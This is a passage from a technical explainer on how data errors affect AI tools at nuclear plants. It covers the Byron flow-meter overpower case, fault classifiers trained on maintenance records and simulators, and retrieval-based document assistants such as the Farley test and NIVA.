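Engineers overturned that conclusion in early 2004, when they measured the flow at Byron with a radioactive tracer. The test showed that the meter on the common pipe was also reading low and that the venturis had been accurate, according to Kuczynski (2004), in *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*, Byron's report to the regulator. Exelon had been checking one biased meter against another of the same type. The table compares the estimates in NRC's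 *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) with later ones from Kuczynski and from NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 2, 2004* (2004).

| Unit | Power above the licensed limit, August 2003 estimate | Worst case, 2004 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | about 1.5% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | about 0.6% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | judged unaffected | 1.07% |

Exelon first estimated the figure for Braidwood 2 at up to 0.8%. The 2.62% at Byron 1 is about 94 MW of heat, based on the limit of 3,586.6 MW that applied by 2003.

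The tracer test was not a perfect reference either. It gave slightly higher flows than the venturis, and a preliminary calculation for Byron 1 put the difference outside the allowed tolerance. A more detailed analysis of the tolerances brought it inside, according to the plant's *Synopsis of PORC Review of FW Tracer Test Results*. The stronger evidence may be that the discrepancies between the sister units disappeared once the plant went back to the venturis. An odd pattern also disappeared from other plant measurements, which had all been within tolerance but had tended to lie above their expected values.

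The safety consequences were small. Kuczynski reports that accident analyses at 102.62% power, with a further 2% for measurement uncertainty, still met their acceptance criteria. Stone (2004), in *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2 NRC Integrated Inspection Report*, records the inspectors' view that Braidwood 1 had probably exceeded its limit but that this had very low safety significance. However, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's oversight body, classed the condition at Byron 1 as a "significant event", as Crane (2004) told Exelon staff in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*.

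Engineers traced part of the error to pressure pulses in the pipes, which added noise to the ultrasonic signal. Kuczynski calls this explanation incomplete, and Crane wrote in April 2004 that the technical root cause was still unknown. NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) counted 30 US units with the same kind of meter, and NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007) attributed overpower at six plants to the problem. In September 2007, NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses (NRC, 2007). One reason was the assumption that a laboratory calibration would hold in a plant's pipes without further calibration there.

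### What a model would learn from those readings

These errors came from instruments rather than AI, but the wrong power values would have looked normal to anyone who later used the archive as training data.

When Byron 1 dropped the correction in August 2003, Exelon reduced its electrical output by 32 MW. A monitor trained on the earlier records to predict electrical output from calculated reactor power would have scored well on other records from the same years, because they contained the same error. After the change, it would have predicted about 32 MW more than the healthy plant delivered at an indicated 100% power. A real fault can reduce output by about as much. When Salem cleaned debris from one part of its condenser in 2018, output rose by 30 to 40 MW. An engineer at Byron might therefore have searched for a condenser blockage when there was none.

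Subtracting a fixed amount would not fully correct such a model, because Exelon found that the meter's bias varied with power level. A model trained on pooled data from both plants could also learn that Byron's turbines were more efficient than Braidwood's, when at least part of the difference came from the meters.

### One bad sensor, several bad estimates

Many monitors estimate each sensor's reading from the readings of related sensors, so that engineers can see which instrument has drifted and needs recalibration. This is called online calibration monitoring. However, a faulty sensor's reading is also used in the estimates for related sensors and can distort them.

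For example, three sensors, A, B and C, might all measure a true temperature of 70 °C. A simple monitor estimates each sensor's reading as the average of the other two.

| Fault | Readings A, B, C (°C) | Estimates (°C) | Residuals (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 3 °C high | 73, 70, 70 | 70, 71.5, 71.5 | +3, −1.5, −1.5 |
| A and B both read 3 °C high | 73, 73, 70 | 71.5, 71.5, 73 | +1.5, +1.5, −3 |

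When only A is wrong, it has the largest residual, but B and C appear to read low. With an alarm threshold of 1 °C, the monitor flags all three. Some monitors include a sensor's own reading when they estimate its value. In this example, every estimate would then be 71 °C and A's residual would fall from 3 °C to 2 °C, so the monitor would understate the drift.

When sensors A and B share an error, C looks faulty although it is the only accurate one. A technician who trusted the monitor would adjust C to match them. Byron's correction factor was a much simpler calculation, but it failed in a similar way. Two sets of ultrasonic meters read low, and the plant adjusted the accurate venturis to match.

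Real monitors use more sensors and more elaborate models, which usually dilutes the effect of a single fault. This helps little when several sensors share a cause of error, such as the same calibration equipment. Nuclear plant staff do not rely on a single source of data to make a decision, as Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, but using several sources protects against error only to the extent that the sources are independent.

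### What repair records leave out

To label readings as healthy or faulty, a developer needs to know when the fault began, but a work order mainly records when someone dealt with it. In one case at Salem, debris built up in a waterbox, the chamber through which river water enters the condenser tubes. Agarwal and colleagues report that an upward drift was identified on 23 July 2018 and that the waterbox was cleaned on 25 August, 33 days (792 hourly readings) later.

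A developer who labelled only the last week before the cleaning as fouled would mark 624 of the readings taken after the drift began, or 79%, as healthy. The tool would then learn to give no warning until the blockage was severe. Labelling all 60 days before the cleaning as fouled would be the opposite mistake, because the first 27 days came before the identified drift.

The waterbox may already have been partly fouled before 23 July, in the period that looked healthy. The current drawn by the pump's motor rose from 231 to 245 amps during the drift, then fell to 220 amps after the cleaning, well below where it had started. The difference could also come from a change in river temperature, which affects the motor current.

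Preventive maintenance also hides faults, because plants replace many parts on a schedule, whatever their condition. Suppose a plant replaces its pump seals after five years. Of 100 seals, 8 fail early and 92 are still working when they are removed, but 20 of those 92 are badly worn and would have failed within another year. The records show no failure for those 20, so their final readings may enter the training set as normal, and a fault classifier would then learn to treat the signs of a worn seal as harmless. Statisticians call such records censored because they show only that the seal lasted at least five years.

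A main reason for building these tools is to replace fixed maintenance schedules with maintenance based on equipment condition, but records collected under a fixed schedule contain little evidence of what happens without one.

The codes that technicians choose when closing a job can also introduce errors. Suppose an alarm leads them to remove a transmitter, test it on a bench and close the job as "no fault found". Either the alarm was false or the fault appears only when the device is hot or vibrating. Labelling all such cases as normal mislabels some real faults. Leaving them out removes many of the hardest cases from the test set, so the test overstates the tool's performance.

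Inconsistent codes can make a classifier suggest the less likely fault. For example, crews might log 60 seal failures under three codes: 25 as "seal leak", 20 as "mechanical seal" and 15 as "pump leak". They might log 30 bearing failures under one code, "bearing". If a pattern of readings is equally common under all four codes, a classifier trained on these records gives "bearing" a probability of 33% and "seal leak" 28%. It therefore suggests a bearing fault, although a seal failure is twice as likely.

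### The Salem waterbox study

Agarwal and colleagues searched work orders and operators' logs to find when waterboxes had been fouled. They then trained several models to tell fouled from healthy operation. One, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the rise in water temperature across the condenser, three motor temperatures and the motor current.

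They trained it on 13,768 samples from every pump except 13B and tested it on 1,566 samples from 13B. It classified 91.4% of the training samples and 89.3% of the test samples correctly. The report also gives the model's recall, the share of each class that it identifies correctly, as 0.91 for healthy samples and 0.92 for fouled ones. Overall accuracy must lie between the two recalls, so these figures are consistent with the training result but not the test result.

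Holding out a whole pump is a much better test than splitting the samples at random, but pump 13B was not fully independent of the others because it drew on the same river and the same plant kept its maintenance records. Each waterbox was also connected to more than one pump, so the outlet temperature was that of water from several pumps. The temperature rise was the model's most influential input, and the rise measured for 13B may partly reflect pumps in the training set. The researchers also tested another model, a random forest, on separate time periods and found at least one case of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data much better than new data.

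The study used 15,334 labelled samples, fewer than one pump's hourly readings over two years. Judging by the reported scores, about half the samples came from fouled waterboxes. In daily use the proportion would probably be far lower. If waterboxes were fouled 5% of the time and the recalls stayed at 0.91 and 0.92, only about 35% of the model's fouling alarms would be correct.

Some inputs also carried less information about fouling than their names suggest. Plant engineers regard motor current as one of the main signs of a fouled waterbox, but the model made little use of it. The current sometimes rises with fouling and sometimes falls, it varies with river temperature, and Salem's records of it begin only in October 2017. The temperature of the motor's outboard bearing followed the seasons, and the researchers warn that it may reflect the weather more than the motor's condition. If debris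 were heavier at certain times of year, a model could learn to recognise the season instead of the blockage, and would then do worst in a year when the debris came early.

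## What happens when the data leave out faults or operating states?

Debris fouled Salem's waterboxes often enough to give developers thousands of labelled readings, but most plants have few or no records of their most serious faults. Their data may also lack whole operating states, such as startup or reduced power. A tool built on such data can miss a real fault, raise alarms about normal operation or identify the wrong fault with high confidence.

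### Why plants have so few examples

Engineers design and maintain nuclear plants to prevent serious faults, so a well-run plant seldom records one. Kim, Choi and Moon of Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, report in *Development of Convolutional Neural Networks to Diagnose Abnormal Status* that operating procedures cover about 200 abnormal states, but real plants have only a limited history of such events. Even in a fleet of 25 reactors, a fault that occurs once in 200 years at a given reactor would occur only about once every eight years, so collecting ten examples would take about 80 years.

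Plants cannot cause such faults on purpose either. In a loss-of-coolant accident, for example, a break in the reactor's cooling circuit lets water escape faster than other systems can replace it, which can damage the core. In *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, Wood, Montana and colleagues consider such fault data unfeasible to obtain, so they generated theirs with RELAP5, a reactor simulation program. In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also tested their fault classifier on simulated data, although two of them work for a Chinese plant operator.

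Unlike repair records, simulated data have labels that are always correct for the simulated plant, because the developer chooses the fault, its severity and its starting time.

### The NRC's recirculation-pump study

NRC staff tried this approach in September 2025. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) used an operator-training simulator to build an anomaly detector and a fault classifier for recirculation pumps. These pumps drive water through a boiling water reactor's core, and the reactor's power changes with the flow.

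The team ran the simulator at steady full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities once a second. They selected seven of these as inputs: reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals. They chose these seven by expert judgement, helped by plots of how the simulated plant responded to pump malfunctions.

The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. Because it trained only on normal readings, it should reconstruct those well and others badly. The mean squared error between the readings and their reconstruction therefore serves as an alarm signal.

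The team trained the classifier to recognise six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each of the two pumps. They simulated each one 500 times, at severities from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and the malfunction began five seconds in. They split the 3,000 runs at random into 2,400 for training, 300 for validation (checks during development) and 300 for testing. The reported accuracy was 99.92%.

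Finally, they tried both models together on 27 simulated hours of operation, each with a malfunction. The detector flagged departures from normal operation, and the classifier then identified the malfunction. The first alarm threshold, the highest error seen on the normal training data, caused false alarms, so the team doubled it. With the new threshold, the models detected and correctly identified the malfunction in all 27 cases. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 5th percentile of 2.1 seconds and a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds.

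### How demanding the tests were

The 99.92% accuracy appears to be a training score, not a test score. Two mistakes in the 2,400 training runs would give 99.92%, and Villarreal and colleagues write of nearly 100% accuracy "on the training data". The 300 test runs could not produce that figure, because one mistake would give 99.67% and no mistakes would give 100%.

The test runs would probably have produced a high score too, because the random split made them easy. This is an inference from the study's design, not one of its findings. If a seal failure of 10.0% severity was in the test set, there was a 96% chance that the training set contained the same failure at 9.9% or 10.1%. The simulator is deterministic (the same settings produce the same readings), so these runs would be almost identical. The classifier could do well by matching each test run to the most similar training run. A harder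 test would have excluded a whole band of severities, such as 20% to 30%, from training.

The 27 combined cases have a similar weakness. They used severities such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 25%, all among the 500 levels simulated for the classifier. The malfunctions started at different times, between 10 and 30 minutes into the run, but every run began from the same simulated plant state. Even for cases like these, 27 successes are too few to rule out an appreciable failure rate.

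Doubling the threshold also made the detector less sensitive. On normal data the error averaged 0.62. Suppose its highest value was 0.80, making the original threshold 0.80 and the doubled one 1.60. A malfunction would then have to add 0.98 to the average error to exceed the doubled threshold, compared with 0.18 for the original. Because the error grows with the square of the deviation, the malfunction would have to push the readings about 2.3 times as far from normal. The detector still caught the mildest simulated faults, but real readings are likely to be noisier, and a plant might have to raise the threshold further.

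### A leak that the inputs did not show

Villarreal and colleagues then added a seventh malfunction, a leaking heat-exchanger tube. They trained a new classifier on all seven malfunctions, using the same seven inputs as before. It performed worse than the original, though the report gives no figure for the drop in performance. Adding the leak also affected the results for the six earlier malfunctions. The anomaly detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation.

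The new classifier's training data included labelled leaks, although the report's summary describes this as a test on "a new malfunction". According to the team, the classifier failed because the seven inputs did not capture the plant's response to the leak.

If a leak leaves all seven inputs unchanged, the readings are equally likely with and without it. By Bayes' theorem, even a perfect model can then only return the prior odds of a leak, so another 50,000 simulated leaks would not help. The developers would need an input that responds to the leak.

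The study does not explain how the leak disturbed the results for the other malfunctions, but some of those malfunctions may resemble leaks. Suppose 20 of the 500 upper-seal runs are so mild that they look like a leak. The original classifier could label this pattern "upper seal failure" and be right every time. If the developers add 500 leaks that look the same, 500 of the 520 runs with this pattern are leaks. Labelling them all "leak" now produces the fewest errors, but the classifier gets all 20 seal failures wrong.

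The team's choice of inputs may have contributed. They chose them by looking at how the plant responded to pump malfunctions, which favours quantities that reveal those malfunctions. One of the 39 unused quantities might have revealed the leak, but the team did not test this. Villarreal and colleagues suggest that developers could select inputs through data analysis instead of expert judgement, but this would help only if the data included the fault.

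A missing fault and a missing input therefore cause different failures and need different remedies.

| | Inputs respond to the fault | Inputs do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data include the fault** | The classifier can learn to name it | The classifier can only guess from how common the fault was in training |
| **Training data omit the fault** | An anomaly detector may flag it, but the classifier will name another fault | Neither model can notice it |

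Adding examples fixes only the lower left case. In the right-hand column the plant needs another measurement, which may mean installing a sensor.

### A fault that is new to the classifier

The NRC's original classifier could output only six malfunctions, with no option for "normal" or "unknown". It would label even a healthy pump with one of the six, so the team placed the anomaly detector in front of it. When the detector correctly flags an unfamiliar fault, the classifier still mislabels it as one of the six.

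It may also appear confident. The classifier gives each malfunction a raw score, *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of fault *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*) over all faults.

Suppose an unfamiliar fault gets a score of 2 for upper seal failure and −1 for each of the other five malfunctions. The probability of upper seal failure is then 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 5 × 0.37), or about 80%. Scores of −8 and −11 would also give 80%, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentage shows how upper seal failure compares with the other five malfunctions, but not whether any of the six fits the fault.

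Tang and colleagues point out that most data-driven methods assume that training and test data contain the same classes. Letting the classifier answer "unknown" removes that assumption but creates a trade-off. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes this trade-off for industrial processes. Staff may make the wrong decision if the tool mistakes an unknown fault for a familiar state, but they have more work if it too often labels familiar states unknown.

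A detector that learns only normal behaviour does not need examples of each fault, and some evidence from a real reactor suggests this can work. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, trained neural networks on normal data from PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. The networks predicted eight reactor signals, and large differences between predicted and measured values indicated a problem. The system detected falsified signals with more than 93% accuracy and a false positive rate below 1%.

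These figures are encouraging and come from real measurements, but they are for detecting data tampering, in which an attacker replaces the true readings with old ones. A worn pump could affect the readings quite differently. The false-positive rate could also be too high for continuous use. At 1%, a monitor that checked a healthy plant once a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

### Reduced power and slow faults

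The NRC's detector was trained on only one operating state. Simulated power averaged 98.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a planned reduction to 90% would be almost 18 standard deviations below the average. A detector trained on so narrow a range would probably treat healthy operation at 90% as a fault. Villarreal and colleagues did not test the detector at reduced power, but they say such testing may be necessary. They give coastdown, the period before refuelling when a reactor's power declines, as one example of normal operation below full power.

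Adding data from lower power levels could hide faults if the model does not learn how the inputs relate to one another. For example, a pump flow that is normal at 90% power may indicate a failing pump at 100%. To learn which flows are normal at each power level, the model needs examples across the whole range. However, according to *A Fault Diagnosis Framework for Pressurized Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), collecting and labelling enough data to cover every operating condition is unrealistic, partly because plants adjust their output to the needs of the electricity grid.

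The malfunctions in the NRC's training data also all appeared instantly, whether mild or severe, with readings changing abruptly five seconds into each run. A real seal may wear for months, and the debris at Salem built up over 33 days. The team is uncertain how the classifier would respond to a fault that developed slowly.

Changed operating conditions can hide a fault. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2024) reports tests on real pumps at two stations, using fault detectors adapted from one station to the other. One pump developed a seal leak soon after a repair, while it was running under unstable and unusual conditions. All the existing methods in the comparison missed the leak. The new method, which keeps adapting to current data, raised an alarm only on the last day before staff reported the fault, which may not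 leave enough time to plan a repair. Continuous adaptation can also hide a slow fault, as monthly retraining did in the earlier example.

### Moving a tool to another plant

A plant without fault data could adapt a model trained on plentiful data from another source, such as a plant that has recorded faults. This is called transfer learning. *Cross-domain fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plant bearings* (Zio, 2025) reports an average accuracy of about 95% in judging the severity of bearing faults from only three, five or eight training examples per class. As the experiments by Vieira and colleagues showed, such a figure means much more if none of the test bearings appeared in the training data.

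Moving a diagnosis model between whole reactors appears to be harder. *A Fault Diagnosis Framework* moves a model from a simulated reactor with three cooling loops to a simulated AP1000, a Westinghouse design. The data for both reactors covered normal operation and four accidents: a steam-line break, a loss of coolant, and tube ruptures in either of two steam generators. The new method raised overall accuracy on the AP1000 from 72.5% to 80.5%. Average recall for the accidents, which were the less common classes, was 74.5%, so the tool still misidentified about a quarter of accident cases.

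These conditions were fairly favourable. Both simulated plants ran at full power, and every accident started at the same moment. The same program, PCTRAN, produced the data for both plants, so a real reactor could differ more from either simulation than the two simulations differ from each other.

Wood and colleagues trained models to detect accidents at a target plant that had supplied only normal data. They combined this unlabelled data with normal and accident data from a simulated 3,600 MW plant, and trained the models to find features that looked alike at both plants. They tested the method on two target plants, a similar large plant with a different operating history and faster pumps, and a small 50 MW plant. They report that it could still detect loss-of-coolant accidents at both. This suggests that a plant could combine its own normal readings with fault data from another plant. But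 both target plants were also simulated, and the breaks were sudden, so the result does not show that the method would work at a real plant.

### Moving from a simulator to a plant

A simulator can introduce a systematic error even when it models a fault correctly. Suppose a simulated seal has a normal pressure of 70 bar and a leak lowers it by 4 bar. A classifier trained on these data might place the boundary between normal and leaking halfway, at 68 bar. The table shows the results at two real plants where a leak also lowers the pressure by 4 bar but the normal pressure differs.

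| | Healthy pressure (bar) | Pressure with a leak (bar) | Result with a boundary at 68 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 70 | 66 | Correct in both cases |
| Plant X | 67 | 63 | Calls the healthy seal a leak |
| Plant Y | 73 | 69 | Misses the leak |

Developers often add random noise to simulated data to make them more realistic. Fang and colleagues, for example, added noise with a standard deviation of 5% to every variable. Adding noise can make a model less sensitive to scatter, but symmetrical noise would leave the boundary at 68 bar, so the errors at both plants would remain.

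Cho and Lee propose giving the model trends instead of raw values in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*. In the example, a rule that flags a drop of more than 2 bar would work at both plants. It would fail if the seal was already leaking when monitoring began, or if the pressure fell too slowly for the tool to detect.

Simulated data may also be cleaner than real plant data. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* that an accident can disable the sensors a diagnosis tool depends on. They added noise and gaps to simulated accident data during training, and report that their method remained effective with up to 40% of the data missing. Developers can reproduce known flaws like these, but cannot easily reproduce differences that nobody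 has measured.

Simulated and real data can have such differences even when their summary statistics agree closely. *Onnes* (2026) describes a simulator of the refrigerators that cool quantum computers. The simulator's noise levels and the correlations between its sensors were within a few percent of those in real equipment, but a classifier trained to distinguish simulated from real data still did so perfectly (AUC 1.00). The comparison included only 42 stretches of real data, and some of the differences may not matter for finding faults.

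The effect on fault detection can be severe. *FactoryNet* (2026) reports an experiment on how well models recognised that a robot arm was carrying a box of twice the normal weight. A model trained on real data scored 0.94, while one trained on a simulator that had not been calibrated to the robot scored 0.40 (interval 0.29 to 0.51), which is no better than guessing. Nuclear simulators are calibrated far more than that one, so the result is best taken as a warning about the worst case.

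*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) comes closer to a power plant's situation. It reports tests of anomaly detectors on a simulated industrial process and a real plant, with deliberate disturbances constructed the same way for both and a fixed limit on false alarms. The performance measured on the simulation did not carry over to the plant, except for comparisons between broad families of detectors. A vendor's simulator results might therefore help a plant choose a type of detector, but they are a poor guide to how many faults the detector would catch there.

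### The case for simulators

Developers can fairly argue that simulators are the only safe way to obtain enough data on severe faults. Without simulated data, a classifier would have no examples of the accidents that matter most. Data from real plants also have large gaps. At the plant studied in *Adversarial Process Disturbances*, 96.4% of the labelled segments came from steady operation, and none came from startup, shutdown or periods of trouble.

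Combining plant and simulator data is the practical solution, but doing so carelessly can give a classifier a shortcut. If all the normal examples come from the plant and all the faults come from a simulator, the classifier can learn to recognise simulated data instead of faults. It would score almost perfectly on a test set made in the same way and might then classify every real fault as normal. The X-ray networks that learned to recognise hospitals made the same kind of error. Including simulated normal operation, as Wood and colleagues did, makes the shortcut less useful because simulated data then no longer always indicate a fault.

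Normal data from real equipment can also show, without any fault data, how often a detector raises false alarms. *Onnes* describes an anomaly detector trained on 281 stretches of healthy data from real refrigerators and tested for false alarms on 188 others. Any plant with a data historian could run a similar check without waiting for a fault. Villarreal and colleagues recommend trying simulator-trained models on real operating data and then fine-tuning them with such data.

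Missed faults are much harder to measure than false alarms. Dahm and colleagues write that the lack of real-world data on falsified signals makes it impossible to validate detection methods, especially their false-negative rates. The same difficulty applies to loss-of-coolant accidents. A plant can count a tool's false alarms, but it has to rely largely on simulation to estimate how often the tool would miss a severe accident.

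## How do errors in documents reach assistants built on language models?

Equipment monitors work on measured or simulated sensor readings, while document assistants work on text. An error in that text can reach an assistant's answers either because the language model learned it in training or because the assistant retrieved it from a store of documents when someone asked a question.

### What the model absorbs in training

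A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training uses the same loss as a fault classifier, −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text.

Suppose the training text includes 100 passages on the design pressure of a containment, the strong building around a reactor. In 80 of them the figure is 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and in the other 20 it is 54. If nothing else in the passages distinguishes the plants, the average loss is

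−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of "55". This is lowest at *p* = 0.8. An engineer at a plant with a 54 psig containment would therefore usually get the answer 55, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the correct one. Every document in the example could be accurate for its own plant. The error comes from the mix, as it did when a classifier learned from the wrong share of faults.

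Naming the plant in the question helps only if the training text linked that plant to its own figure often enough. The language of the documents also matters. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025) describes a comparison in which several models checked financial documents for compliance and did much worse on the German ones than on the English ones. Plants with documents in Swedish or Finnish could have a similar problem.

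### What the assistant retrieves

Developers try to rely less on the model's training by giving it documents to read, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model also turns the user's question into a list, and the system picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. The language model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer.

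This lets staff add a new document at any time without retraining the model, and the answer can cite a page. Sütfeld and Thore mention a small study in which ChatGPT-3.5 answered questions about a Canadian reactor design. It did better with access to a textbook than without one on all criteria but one.

However, a passage can be similar to the question but not apply to the user's plant or no longer be in force. Suppose a plant changes a limit in a procedure, and its archive holds one copy of the new text and nine copies of the old text in training handouts and past applications. The ten passages are almost identical, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. If the system retrieves five, the new text has about a 50% chance of being among them, and even then the other four give the old limit.

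### One question about the Farley plant

A real example comes from *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (2025), in which Mapes, Giraud and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) tested whether an assistant could help staff draft an application for a power uprate, which is permission to run a reactor at higher power. They gave the assistant 20 documents, totalling 6,662 pages, for the Joseph M. Farley plant. The documents included the plant's own safety analysis report and generic material that the NRC publishes for plants of the same type.

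Farley's containment has a design pressure of 54 psig. When the researchers asked for "the peak design pressure of the containment", the assistant answered 55. It had retrieved the generic document, where 55 appears in square brackets. The brackets probably mean that each plant should insert its own value, but the assistant left them out. A reader who checked the source would have found 55 on a genuine regulatory page.

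The error is less than 2%, but it is on the unsafe side. If an accident analysis for the uprate predicted a peak of 54.5 psig, the plant would appear to pass while exceeding its real limit.

When the researchers shortened the question to "Peak design pressure containment", the assistant retrieved Farley's own report instead and changed its answer to 54. However, it attributed the figure to a table that does not contain it.

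Three more questions failed in other ways:

- Asked whether the containment spray system keeps pressure below the design limit, the assistant retrieved irrelevant text and answered from its training instead. The answer agreed with Farley's safety report, but the retrieved text did not support it.
- In another answer it expanded MSLB, which stands for "main steam line break", as "Minor Stationary Leak". Its instructions had told it not to invent information.
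- Asked directly what MSLB meant, it replied that it did not know. The meaning was in the store, and an ordinary text search could have found it.

The first of these shows how training can take over when retrieval fails. The user sees a fluent answer in both cases.

Mapes and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases do not show how often errors occur. The study used Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, and a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model might detect the square brackets, but it cannot use a page that the system never retrieves. The one successful case was easy because the researchers had turned a sentence from the store into the question, so the two shared nearly all their words.

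Real archives are far larger than the collection used in the Farley test. The databases at Diablo Canyon in California hold about 2 billion pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. That is about 300,000 times as many, so they could contain more old revisions and near-duplicates.

### NIVA

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, uses retrieval on documents from across the US industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sponsored it, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, managed the project. Atomic Canyon built it after a competitive selection. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) also lists the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the plant operator Constellation as technical contributors. The oversight committee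 includes four more power companies.

NIVA launched in August 2026 with two assistants. One answers questions using NRC guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The other searches the industry's accounts of past events and problems (operating experience) by meaning instead of exact words. These accounts cover only what plants reported.

Both assistants retrieve text with FERMI, a family of embedding models that Atomic Canyon trained on about 53 million pages of NRC records. The company had found that commercial models handled nuclear jargon poorly. Its head of engineering, Richard Klafter, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the wrong content causes language models to hallucinate, or generate false statements. Training on nuclear text should help FERMI recognise what a question is about, but may not help it choose between two similar pages when one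 is generic and the other is specific to a plant.

NIVA covers the industry's shared knowledge. A separate Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, connects to a plant's own licensing documents, procedures and maintenance history, according to World Nuclear News. A NIVA user who asked about one plant's design might therefore get an answer that is true of the industry in general but not necessarily of that plant.

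Companies including Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Austin's slides from March 2026 carry a warning that every screenshot shows "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The slides also list a third tool, for troubleshooting degraded equipment, as due in the second quarter of 2026. Of the three tools, this one would be the most closely involved in decisions about equipment. In August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

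Atomic Canyon promises that NIVA will "surface the right record instead of a keyword match". World Nuclear News's coverage of the launch gives no figure for how often NIVA finds the right record, and it doesn't list any questions that staff should not use it for.

### Missing measurements

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions with agreed answers, could supply such a figure. In September 2025, Atomic Canyon and INL announced what they called the first comprehensive benchmark suite for language models and retrieval in nuclear applications. They allowed six months to assemble the data, define the tasks and write a technical summary, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). That period would have ended around March 2026, but neither World Nuclear News nor Axios mentions a score from the suite in its report on NIVA's launch in August 2026.

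Atomic Canyon promised to release the benchmark's data, scoring criteria and software under open licences, so that rivals and critics could check them. But the company sells nuclear assistants and would be helping to write the test for them. The benchmark also covers public nuclear documents, and FERMI was trained on the NRC's public records, so a good score might not carry over to a plant's private files. The bearing classifiers similarly did well on bearings that were already in their training data.

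In a text finished in December 2024, Sütfeld and Thore reported that independent tests of commercial assistants for training and troubleshooting were hard to find. The material published about NIVA provides no such tests, and the Farley cases come from a research set-up. There appears to be no independent accuracy figure available for a deployed nuclear assistant.

Evidence of other benefits is also thin. ScottMadden, the consultancy that published *AI in Nuclear Operations*, has tracked more than 60 AI deployments at over 10 US nuclear operators. About 60% of them are in active use but have no quantified operating benefit. Engineers and managers report saving time, but that doesn't show that the answers they get are correct.

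### Sorting condition reports

Plants also use language technology to sort condition reports. A typical US plant may receive 10,000 or more a year. A team of senior staff decides how serious each one is and who should deal with it. These decisions can vary with the reviewer's experience, as Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* notes in describing models that the operator Xcel built for the task. (CAP stands for corrective action program, the process that handles the reports.)

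EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the vendor Nuclearn wrote under contract, explains how to build such a tool. Developers collect tens of thousands of old reports and keep only the information that was available when staff made each decision. They then train a model to predict those decisions. The labels therefore record what staff decided, which may differ from what was wrong with the equipment.

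Training tends to average out the differences between strict and lenient reviewers, and the model may be more consistent than the people it learned from. But training cannot average out a misjudgement that all the reviewers share. And if staff never reported a fault, the model has no example of it.

EPRI suggests letting the tool act alone only when its confidence is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrong decision ÷ (value of a right one + cost of a wrong one).

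In EPRI's example, a correct automatic decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the threshold is 2,400 ÷ 2,500, or 96%.

Suppose an archive contains 40 reports of a valve that sticks occasionally. Reviewers rated 39 as minor, although a proper investigation would have found 20 of them serious. The model learns to call such reports minor with 97.5% confidence, which is above the threshold. For the next 40 reports, the plant expects 39 correct decisions and one error, a net gain of $1,500. If 20 are serious, it loses $48,000 on those and saves $2,000 on the other 20.

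EPRI warns that confidence values are almost always miscalibrated and recommends starting with very high thresholds. A threshold of 99% would have sent these reports to a person, unless the reviewers had rated several hundred similar reports and judged them all minor.

Errors also accumulate when a tool fills in several fields. If it is right 95% of the time on each field and the errors are independent, about 60% of reports with ten fields will be free of error. EPRI advises plants to compare the tool with people instead of demanding perfection, and puts human accuracy at 95–99% on most decisions. The comparison is fair in principle, but the figure for human accuracy is based on anecdotal experience. If past decisions are also used as the test labels, a model that repeated every mistake in them would score 100%.

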